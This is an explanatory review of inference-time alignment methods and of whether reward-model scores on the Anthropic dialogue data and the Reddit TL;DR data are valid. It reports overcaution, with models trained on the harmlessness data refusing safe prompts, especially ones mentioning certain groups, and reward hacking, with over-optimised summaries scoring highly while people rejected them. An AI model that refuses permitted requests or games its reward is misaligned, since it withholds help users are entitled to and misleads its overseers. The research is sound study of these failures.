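# Evaluating inference-time alignment methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, and whether reward-model judgments are valid

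## What inference-time alignment is and how its gains are measured

Inference-time alignment is a way to make a language model's answers more useful or less harmful without retraining the model. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers mostly change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and instead change how the model's answer is produced. Some draw several complete answers and pick one, while others influence the choice of tokens as the model writes. The unchanged model is called the base model, and researchers usually judge whether a method has improved the answers by comparing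 them with the base model's.

Inference-time alignment is appealing for its flexibility. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that a fine-tuned model takes little computation to run but leaves little room to change the goal afterwards, whereas an inference-time add-on lets developers swap or combine goals on the same base model. The add-on requires extra computation for every answer.

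Researchers mostly report gains from inference-time alignment on three tests: helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and short summaries of Reddit posts. None of these has an answer key that a program could check outputs against, so researchers need another way to score them. They most often use a second model trained on human preferences.

### From preferences to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are comparisons: someone reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To get from choices to numbers, most researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of a preference to a difference in scores:

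P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe for training a reward model. The model usually begins as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer that turns the text into a single score, r. For each comparison, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the preferred text scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the weights change mostly in response to mistakes.

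The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma that the predicted preferences don't change if the reward is shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Training therefore doesn't determine the level of the scores from one prompt to the next, so a score of 3.1 for a recipe and 1.4 for a letter of condolence doesn't mean that the recipe is better written. If both scores were for recipes answering the same request, they would mean about an 85% chance that a rater would pick the first.

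The formula also assumes that a number for each response underlies people's choices, but nobody observes such a number. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that when only comparisons are available, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering.

### Three families of method

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws N independent responses to the prompt from the base model, scores each with the reward model (called the guiding reward model in this role), and returns the response with the highest score. With N = 1, this is just the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several experiments in which best-of-N matched or beat fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

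Its only dial is N, and it always takes the top scorer, even when the top score is a fluke. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a gentler version. The first two steps are the same, but the last is a lottery in which each response has a chance proportional to exp(λr). Suppose four responses score 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. With λ = 1 their chances are 8%, 13%, 21% and 58%. With λ = 5 the top one wins 99% of the time, and as λ grows further the method turns into ordinary best-of-N. At λ = 0 all four have equal chances, which amounts to using the base model. (The original paper divides the reward by λ, so a large λ there means weak selection. The form exp(λr) is the one that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use.)

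Soft best-of-N approximates a "tilted" distribution, which is obtained by multiplying the base model's probability of each possible response by exp(λr) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The tilted distribution gives the highest mean reward for a given departure from the base model. Computing it for a real model is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Soft best-of-N needs only samples, and for a fixed λ, its gap from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

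Guided decoding scores responses before they are finished, which is difficult because half a sentence has no obvious score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of many such methods, which apply a scoring function to the unfinished text and add the weighted score to the log-probability of each candidate token. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer to estimate a value V, the average reward the finished response would get if the base model continued from this point.

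Guidance by token multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by exp(λV), where V is the token's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and samples a token. If the base model gives 60% to a token that opens an insult and 40% to a civil one, and their values are 0 and 1, then setting λ = 1 raises the civil token to 64%. Guidance by block applies best-of-N to one block at a time. It samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there until the response ends. The user can start reading after the first block, and Mudgal and colleagues report that this method reached the same reward as whole-response selection with up to ten times fewer samples.

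### Mean reward, win rate and drift

Mean reward is the average score a reward model gives a method's responses over a set of test prompts. A mean reward of 2.4 has no meaning by itself, because the level of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. The difference between two methods' mean rewards is meaningful if the same reward model scored both on the same prompts, because the arbitrary levels then cancel. The size of that difference still depends on the reward model's scale. Multiplying all its scores by ten would make the gain from best-of-N ten times as large without changing the responses it returns.

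Win rate avoids the problem of units. It is the share of prompts on which a judge (whatever scores the finished outputs) rates the method's response above a comparison response. Ties normally count half, so 50% means no improvement. Mudgal and colleagues count only strict wins, which lowers the figure when ties are common. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes win rate against the base model as the typical measure of success in this field. Some evaluations instead compare against a strong model such as GPT-4, as in the pipelines Sriraman and Block mention that are modelled on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. A 60% win rate is harder to achieve against a model like that than against a weak base model.

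Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N's win rate against the base model is at most N/(N + 1) when the same reward model selects and judges the responses. The N candidates and the opponent's response all come from the base model, so each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, and ties can only lower the win rate. For N = 4, the limit is 80%. The argument doesn't require an accurate reward model, so selecting and judging responses by random scores would also give a win rate of 80%.

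The choice between mean reward and win rate can change the verdict on a method. Huang and colleagues earlier measured success by mean true reward and found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block measured it by win rate and proved that best-of-N is optimal if N is tuned properly. They prefer win rate because it matches how researchers train and test reward models. That seems right for most dialogue and summaries, but win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, and Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can order pairs well without ensuring a good mean reward. This matters for harmlessness because a method could be slightly better on 80 prompts out of 100 and disastrous on the other 20, yet still have a win rate of 80%.

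The third quantity, KL divergence, measures how far a method's distribution over responses is from the base model's. To calculate it, one divides each response's probability under the method by its probability under the base model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over responses the method produces. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

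For best-of-N, researchers long used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. To see where it comes from, rank everything the base model could say to a prompt from worst to best and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's place in the ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N draws lands below u only if all of them do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is log N − (N − 1)/N. With N = 4:

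log 4 − 3/4 = 1.386 − 0.75 ≈ 0.64 nats

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, because it in effect assumes that the base model never gives the same response twice. Their extreme example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-4 then returns the worse one with probability 1/16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats. The divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. On real prompts, the bound is loose for questions with few likely answers, such as the capital of France, and fairly tight for long, open-ended replies as long as N is modest.

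| N | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Win rate against the base model, ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Researchers plot win rate against KL divergence from the base model because almost any method can score higher by optimising harder, with a larger N or λ. A single win rate is therefore weak evidence of a method's efficiency. A small divergence suggests that the base model's other abilities have survived. It also keeps the outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Far from that text, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and past some point further selection can lower true quality while the score still rises (over-optimisation). Each setting of N or λ gives one point on the plot, and the better method has the higher win rate at the same divergence.

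Such a plot can mislead in two ways. If the best-of-N curve uses the formula and the other methods' curves use measured values, best-of-N appears too far to the right and looks worse by comparison than it should. The horizontal axis also does not show computation. Best-of-64 has a modest divergence of about 3 nats at most, but it requires generating 64 full responses. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one passes a threshold score. Best-of-N gave a better tradeoff between reward and divergence, but the threshold procedure raised reward more for a given amount of computation.

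### Guiding, judging and validity

An experiment can use a scorer in two roles. A guide selects or steers the outputs, and a judge scores the finished outputs for the results reported in the paper. Mathematical definitions tend to blur the two roles. Beirami and colleagues, for instance, define the win rate with the same reward r that picks the response. This causes no problem in a theorem, because r can stand for whatever one wants to maximise.

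In an experiment, r is a fallible estimate. Khalaf and colleagues call it the proxy reward, as opposed to the true reward, and compare selecting by it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. Similarly, the response with the highest r among many tends to be one that r overrates. A judge that makes the same errors will count this overrating as a gain. Balashankar and colleagues observe that in practice the judge often differs from the training reward, and they use a separate judge in their own experiments.

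A judge's score is valid to the extent that it supports the claim someone draws from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) takes this idea from psychological testing, where researchers also try to measure things that nobody can observe directly. It defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores whatever they contain is poor evidence about which answer is more helpful, even if its scores are consistent. An error that was the same for every answer would not affect the comparison, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still shows which of two rooms is warmer.

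Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Of the articles that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the review's example for alignment benchmarks is "harmlessness". Theoretical work on inference-time alignment doesn't supply the missing evidence of validity. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) point out in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that existing theory starts from a reward model that already meets some standard of accuracy.

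The judge in a given experiment is one of four kinds, and they support different claims.

- The same reward model that guided the method. A high score then shows that the search worked, in that the method found text its guide rates highly. Whether the guide was right remains open.
- Another reward model. This separates the two roles on paper. How much it separates them in fact depends on what the two models share, since two reward models with the same training comparisons may well make the same mistakes.
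- A prompted language model, that is, a general-purpose model with written instructions to compare two responses. Researchers usually defend such a judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) warns that this agreement varies considerably with the dataset and the property in question, and that overall agreement reveals little about whether the model and the people find the same cases hard.
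- People. They come closest to what "helpful" or "a good summary" is supposed to mean, but they are slow and expensive, and their answers aren't beyond question either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that on some content raters have no settled opinion and produce one because someone asked. Agreement with such labels would be meaningless, and a language model that had passed its check against them would carry the fault into every later evaluation.

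## The Anthropic dialogue data: what its helpfulness and harmlessness labels record

Tests of helpful and harmless dialogue usually rest on one set of human choices, which the AI company Anthropic collected from paid online workers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection process. Anthropic wanted the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. Researchers on inference-time alignment now also train guiding reward models on the data, take test prompts from it, and sometimes train the judge on it. A flaw in the labels can therefore affect an experiment at several points.

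### How the workers made their choices

Each worker held a text conversation with a language model. At every turn the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the helpful conversations, workers asked for help with any task that can be done in text, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to get the model to produce toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

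Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with carefully checked labels. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

Most of the data came from US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from the freelance site Upwork. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, not by checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. It assumed that people who write interesting messages also judge replies well.

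Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three versions. The earliest was a language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good assistant dialogue. The next was the same model with best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16. The last was a series of models fine-tuned by RLHF.

| Source of the replies | Helpful comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
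|---|---|---|
| Early assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Early assistant model with best-of-N | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models fine-tuned by RLHF | 22,000 | none |

The lower rows show 74,000 helpfulness comparisons from models already improved with a reward model, but only 2,000 such comparisons for harmlessness. This imbalance matters for inference-time alignment because best-of-N needs a reward model that can distinguish good replies from very good ones.

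Workers could also say how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so the labels used to train a reward model don't record whether a choice was easy or fairly close.

### How often the researchers agreed with the workers

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 test pairs themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects. The sample size leaves a margin of error of about five points either way, and they suspected that these pairs were harder than average, because their reward models also did worse on them. Still, in about a third of the sample, the response labelled "preferred" was not the one the researchers thought was better.

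Noisy labels can still train a good reward model, because one worker's careless mistakes tend to average out over 100,000 comparisons. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the noise. But averaging does not remove habits that the workers share, such as favouring replies with links.

### When the preferred reply is harmful

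For the harmlessness labels, workers pick the more harmful of two replies in a red-teaming conversation, and the other reply is recorded as "chosen", meaning preferred for harmlessness. A chosen reply was therefore judged less harmful than the alternative, but not necessarily harmless. If both replies explain how to rob a petrol station, the one with the less useful instructions is still labelled "chosen".

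The conversation then continues from the worse reply, so it tends to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully explore how badly the model might behave. They acknowledge that it probably isn't ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advise others to let workers pick the better reply. However, in early trials, some workers who had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply found the task confusing and made errors.

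Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined what the preferred replies contain in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They developed three categories using an initial 400 conversations, then hand-labelled a random tenth of the harmlessness data (about 4,200 conversations).

- In 43.7% the preferred reply was harmful. It answered the red-teamer's request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.
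- In 44.5% it was harmless only because the model had failed. It misunderstood the question, repeated it, asked for more information or produced nonsense.
- In 11.8% it was acceptable, because the model declined for reasons of safety or explained what was wrong with the request.

The preferred reply in a pair can still be harmful. In one example, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing, while the preferred one asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

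These percentages depend on the auditors' own judgment, and they labelled most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of labels had similar totals, with 162 and 170 harmful replies, so the overall percentages are more reliable than any single label. The categories are also a little harsh, because they have no obvious place for a sensible answer to an innocent question, and red-teamers asked some of those.

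### What the workers took harm to be

Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the red-teaming prompts by subject. Most of the ten groups covered expected subjects, including racist language, theft, drugs, violence, sexual content and invasions of privacy. They named another group "irrelevant", which included a question about whether time only flows forward. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime.

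The labels don't distinguish the alphabet soup example from the violent crime example, so every pair counts equally. Chehbouni and colleagues object to this "safety bundle", in which one word covers problems that need different remedies. A harmlessness win rate also combines these problems, so it could rise because a method avoids swear words more often, even if the method still gives the same advice on theft.

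The two parts of the dataset also differ in ways that have little to do with harm. Conversations in the helpful part cover topics like cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmlessness part cover topics like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The auditors counted how often 50 terms for groups of people appeared and found that "old", "young" and "American" were over-represented in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part. A model trained on both parts could learn to treat the mere mention of some groups as a sign of harm.

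To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older open models that had not had extensive safety training. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which fine-tunes a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part alone, another on both parts, and a third on both parts after removing every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms (about 4% of the data). They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that may look dangerous, such as a question about terminating a contract, and 200 unsafe ones. For each prompt, they sampled 25 replies and counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry".

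| Model and prompts | Helpful part only | Both parts | Both parts, group terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, safe prompts | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large, unsafe prompts | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe prompts | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe prompts | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, safe prompts | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe prompts | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

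Adding the harmlessness part taught all three models to refuse, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of safe prompts. The auditors then substituted each of the 50 group terms into the XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 large, trained on both parts, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Removing the pairs with group terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate on safe prompts for almost every term.

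This is good evidence that the data can teach a model to associate certain groups with danger. The refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a phrase search counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question" as a refusal. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's outputs after training on both parts of the data, and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Some of the apparent caution is therefore probably confusion that the model learned to express from the many preferred replies that were failures.

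The experiment also relied on fine-tuning. A guiding reward model trained on these pairs might favour the same evasive replies, but it could select them only if the base model produced them, which Chehbouni and colleagues didn't test.

### Small gaps between chosen and rejected replies

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label the chosen and rejected replies in all 160,800 training pairs, with the dataset's two parts merged. The model answered a list of mostly true-or-false questions about each reply, including whether it was helpful, harmless or a refusal. It labelled 94% of the chosen replies harmless, compared with 90% of the rejected ones, and 78% of the chosen replies helpful, compared with 70% of the rejected ones.

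So by these labels, the typical rejected reply was both helpful and harmless. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave the two replies the same answers on both questions. A scorer that knew only those answers would have to guess on these pairs, so it would match the workers' choices only 63.5% of the time (27% plus half of 73%), even if it matched them on every other pair.

A real reward model does better. Revel and colleagues found that one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, matched 74% of the workers' choices, though it had been trained on those pairs. It must have learned something that the two labels don't capture. That could be finer degrees of helpfulness, which a developer would want, or it could be tone and fluency. They also found that the model gave higher scores to replies that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled eloquent or positive in sentiment, even with the other labels held constant.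 Because the average gap in the intended qualities is small, such side effects could easily influence the scores.

The labels also have weaknesses. Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling on 1% of the data with two smaller language models. The new labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and somewhat less on helpfulness, but on sentiment and eloquence the labels were in some cases uncorrelated.

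The harmlessness figure also differs from the audit's by at least about a factor of two, although both used reasonable-sounding definitions of harmlessness on the same data. GPT-4 Turbo judged only about 6% of the chosen replies in the merged data not to be harmless. The harmlessness part makes up about 26% of the training pairs, so even if all of those replies came from that part, they would make up only 22% of its chosen replies. Chehbouni and colleagues put the harmful share at 43.7%. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether the reply was harmless "to the human", and advice on shoplifting doesn't obviously harm the person who asks for it.

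### How one refusal can win and lose

Suppose a user says they are locked out of a flat and asks how to open the door. In reply A, the assistant says it can't help with getting past locks. In reply B, it explains how to slide a plastic card behind a spring latch and suggests calling a locksmith if that fails. In a helpful conversation, the worker picks B, and the data labels B as chosen. In a red-teaming conversation, the worker looks for the more harmful reply and again picks B, but the data labels A as chosen, so the same pick produces the opposite label.

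A reward model that gives each response one score can't represent both preferences. If the pair appeared equally often in both parts, and nothing else in the conversation showed which part it came from, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when the model scored refusing (A) and helping (B) equally. In the actual training set, which is about 74% helpful and 26% harmless, B would score about one point higher (log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05). That gap would reflect how many conversations of each kind Anthropic happened to collect, not a decision about how much help is worth relative to safety.

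In real data the rest of the conversation usually gives some clue. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may in effect first classify the conversation and then score the reply accordingly. Larger models seem better at this. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. But if a reward model mistakes the locked-out tenant for a burglar, it will rank the refusal first, and best-of-N will return the refusal whenever the base model generates one.

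Bai and colleagues found that the conflict is large. A reward model trained on only one part did much worse than chance on the other, so it had learned something close to the opposite of the other part's labels. They also saw the effect in conversation, where some of their early RLHF models told users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. A flat refusal is easy to learn and is enough to score well on most red-teaming prompts. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of the request, which they call "hostage negotiation". Their data contain little guidance on how to do that, because workers never picked the best reply to a harmful request.

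Merging the two parts hides all this. In Revel and colleagues' labels, refusals make up 4.8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies, more likely because they tend to win in one part and lose in the other than because the workers were indifferent to them. The OpenAssistant reward model trained with the Anthropic data scored refusals 0.61 points higher than other replies with the same labels, while an earlier version trained without the data scored them 0.12 points lower.

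A single accuracy figure has the same defect. The merged test set has 6,240 helpful pairs and 2,312 harmless ones. A reward model that got 75% of the helpful pairs right but only 30% of the harmless ones would have an overall accuracy of 63%, which looks mediocre but usable, even though it would score the more harmful reply higher in most of the harmless pairs. Reporting the two accuracies separately would expose the problem and take no extra work. Some later methods go further and train separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

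### The case for using the data anyway

The dataset is large and free to download, so anyone can check a published result or look for faults in the labels, as Chehbouni and Revel and their colleagues did. The people having the conversations made the choices, so they knew what they had asked for, whereas a rater reading someone else's chat has to guess. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so the data also cover follow-up questions, which a set of single prompts would miss.

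There is also evidence that the labels carry the intended signal. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models got 86% right, compared with an average of 75% that another research group had reported for people. Their most confident mistakes were about honesty, where they scored a polished answer with subtle errors above an admission of ignorance. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on both the helpful and harmless parts of the data made all three of their models less toxic than training on the helpful part alone. With toxic prompts, the chance that GPT-2 large would produce something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%.

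Many preferred replies are harmful, but a label can still correctly record that one reply is less harmful than the other, which should help a reward model give the worst replies low scores. The labels are much weaker evidence that the highest-scoring reply is safe, or that it is better than a plain refusal. A method that selects top-scoring replies depends most on those two claims.

Many researchers use the data without making any claim about safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. By their classification, 16 of the papers used the dataset itself, half of them to test a new optimisation algorithm. An algorithm can be good at raising a score whatever the score measures, so the labels' faults matter less in these tests unless the paper calls a higher score "more harmless".

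Researchers still use the dataset despite the audits. Revel and colleagues counted about 108,000 downloads in one month of 2024, and Balashankar and colleagues used both parts to test InfAlign in 2025. A cleaned version now exists, but cleaning can't add comparisons between good and better replies to a harmful request, because the workers were never asked to make them.

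## The Reddit summarisation data: a test that was checked against people

The usual summarisation test uses posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A model reads the post and writes its own TL;DR. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built the standard preference dataset for this task in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The dataset has the same form as Anthropic's dialogue data. Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to judge summaries produced after heavy optimisation against a reward model, and the results show what can happen to quality as the reward model's score keeps rising.

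The dataset contains 123,169 Reddit posts drawn from a public collection of about three million. All of them come from forums that a general reader could follow and have a TL;DR of 24 to 48 tokens. About half come from a forum for relationship advice. The task was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. A good summary faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

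### How labellers compared the summaries

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, gave them feedback and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. Anthropic later took nearly the opposite approach with its dialogue workers.

The labellers first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labellers then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The summaries came from several models and from the original posters. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

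On a subset of these, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The remaining disagreement doesn't look like carelessness, because the researchers, who wrote the instructions, disagreed about as often. The 77% is well above Anthropic's 63%, but agreement depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. In the summarisation data, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

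Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can do on this data. At that rate, if labellers choose independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match at most about 83% of individual labels. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) tested an inference-time method on TL;DR posts using a "gold" reward model with a validation accuracy of 72%. That model predicts a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. This is respectable for a reward model, but a weak basis for treating its scores as the truth.

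Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Some later human checks are much smaller. *MA-RLHF* (2024), which tested a variant of RLHF, had three annotators compare TL;DR summaries from its 7-billion-parameter models and reported 64% agreement on 50 samples. With so few samples, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

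### Ratings of four qualities, and a correction for length

A comparison shows which summary someone preferred but not why, so Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate individual summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

- Coverage is how much of the important information in the post the summary includes. It should also reflect the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice.
- Accuracy is whether the summary's statements match the post. A summary with any claim that the post didn't support could get at most 5.
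- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else the labeller thought important.

The models fine-tuned on human feedback beat those trained only to imitate the posters' TL;DRs on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter version got a perfect overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the TL;DRs themselves.

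The last figure matters for interpreting win rates because many papers compare model summaries with the poster's own. Posters wrote those summaries in passing, often as a joke or a plea. One reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, called such reference summaries "usually noisy". Beating them more than half the time is therefore a modest achievement for a current model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still reports a win rate against them, judged by GPT-4.

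Length also complicates the comparison, because the feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from which model wrote it and the logarithm of the ratio between the two summaries' lengths. They then used the regression to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. This lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the posters' summaries from about 70% to about 65%, so length explained about a quarter of its lead over 50%. The correction assumes that length has the same effect whichever model wrote the summary, but it is far better than leaving length out.

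### What people preferred as optimisation increased

Stiennon and colleagues tested over-optimisation by training a series of models against one reward model. The training objective was the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. They weakened the penalty from one model to the next, so that each could move further from the starting model to raise its score. Labellers then compared every model's summaries with the posters' own.

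With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. As optimisation got stronger, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell behind it and then dropped. By the end, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's choices. The study shows the turning point on a plot of preference against KL divergence but doesn't give a number for it. A number would be of limited use because it would apply to that particular reward model, an earlier and less accurate version of the one used for the main results.

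The heavily optimised summaries were long and strange, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. One described a man who "stubbornly postponees" taking up gymnastics and ended with an obscene demand to change the policy, although the post was not about a policy. Anyone reading a few would have noticed the problem, but the reward model scored them highly. Later experiments fitted curves to this rise and fall, using a gold reward model instead of people.

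These models were fine-tuned, so the result doesn't carry over directly to inference-time methods. Best-of-N can't move nearly as far from the base model. Even with N = 2,048, its KL divergence from that model is at most about 6.6 nats, and it only returns summaries sampled from that model. Text like the gymnastics summary is therefore unlikely, but best-of-N can still choose a candidate whose faults the reward model fails to penalise.

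### Reward models and ROUGE

Before reward models, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is "My landlord kept my deposit. Should I sue?" The summary "I kept my deposit. Should my landlord sue?" uses the same words but swaps the landlord and the tenant. A good paraphrase about a flat's owner, withheld money and going to court would share almost no words with the reference.

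Stiennon and colleagues first compared ROUGE and the reward model by checking how often each matched labellers' choices. For pairs of summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time. For pairs from the feedback-trained models, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model's was 62%. ROUGE was therefore least useful for comparing the best summaries, where researchers most need help.

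The second comparison used best-of-N on the imitation model, with N as high as 2,048 and either ROUGE or a reward model picking the summary. As N increased, people's preference for the ROUGE picks stopped rising sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for the picks of any of the reward models tested, including an earlier one trained on about 75% as much data. The study again plots the peaks without stating the values of N. This comparison is the part of the study closest to inference-time alignment, and it supports using a reward model to select summaries. It also shows that a score useful for choosing among a handful of candidates can stop being useful when there are thousands.

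The researchers also tested what the reward models had learned. Labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in the landlord example, the model picked the original 97.2% of the time. It did less well when an improvement made the summary shorter, preferring the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

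The 2020 win rates come from language models far weaker than today's, but researchers still use the dataset, and any reward model trained on it can have the faults these checks exposed. A reward model's bias towards length matters especially for inference-time methods, because a method that searches for high scores will find longer candidates if they score well.

### What a preferred summary can leave out

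The test measures whether people prefer a short summary of an informal post. A post fits on a page, so a labeller can read all of it. Summaries of a contract or a long report require choices about structure and emphasis that never come up in 35 words, and they take much longer to check. Some evidence suggests that the skill transfers to news. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the study, reports that after a correction for length, people rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above the reference summaries. News articles are still short compared with most documents that people need summarised.

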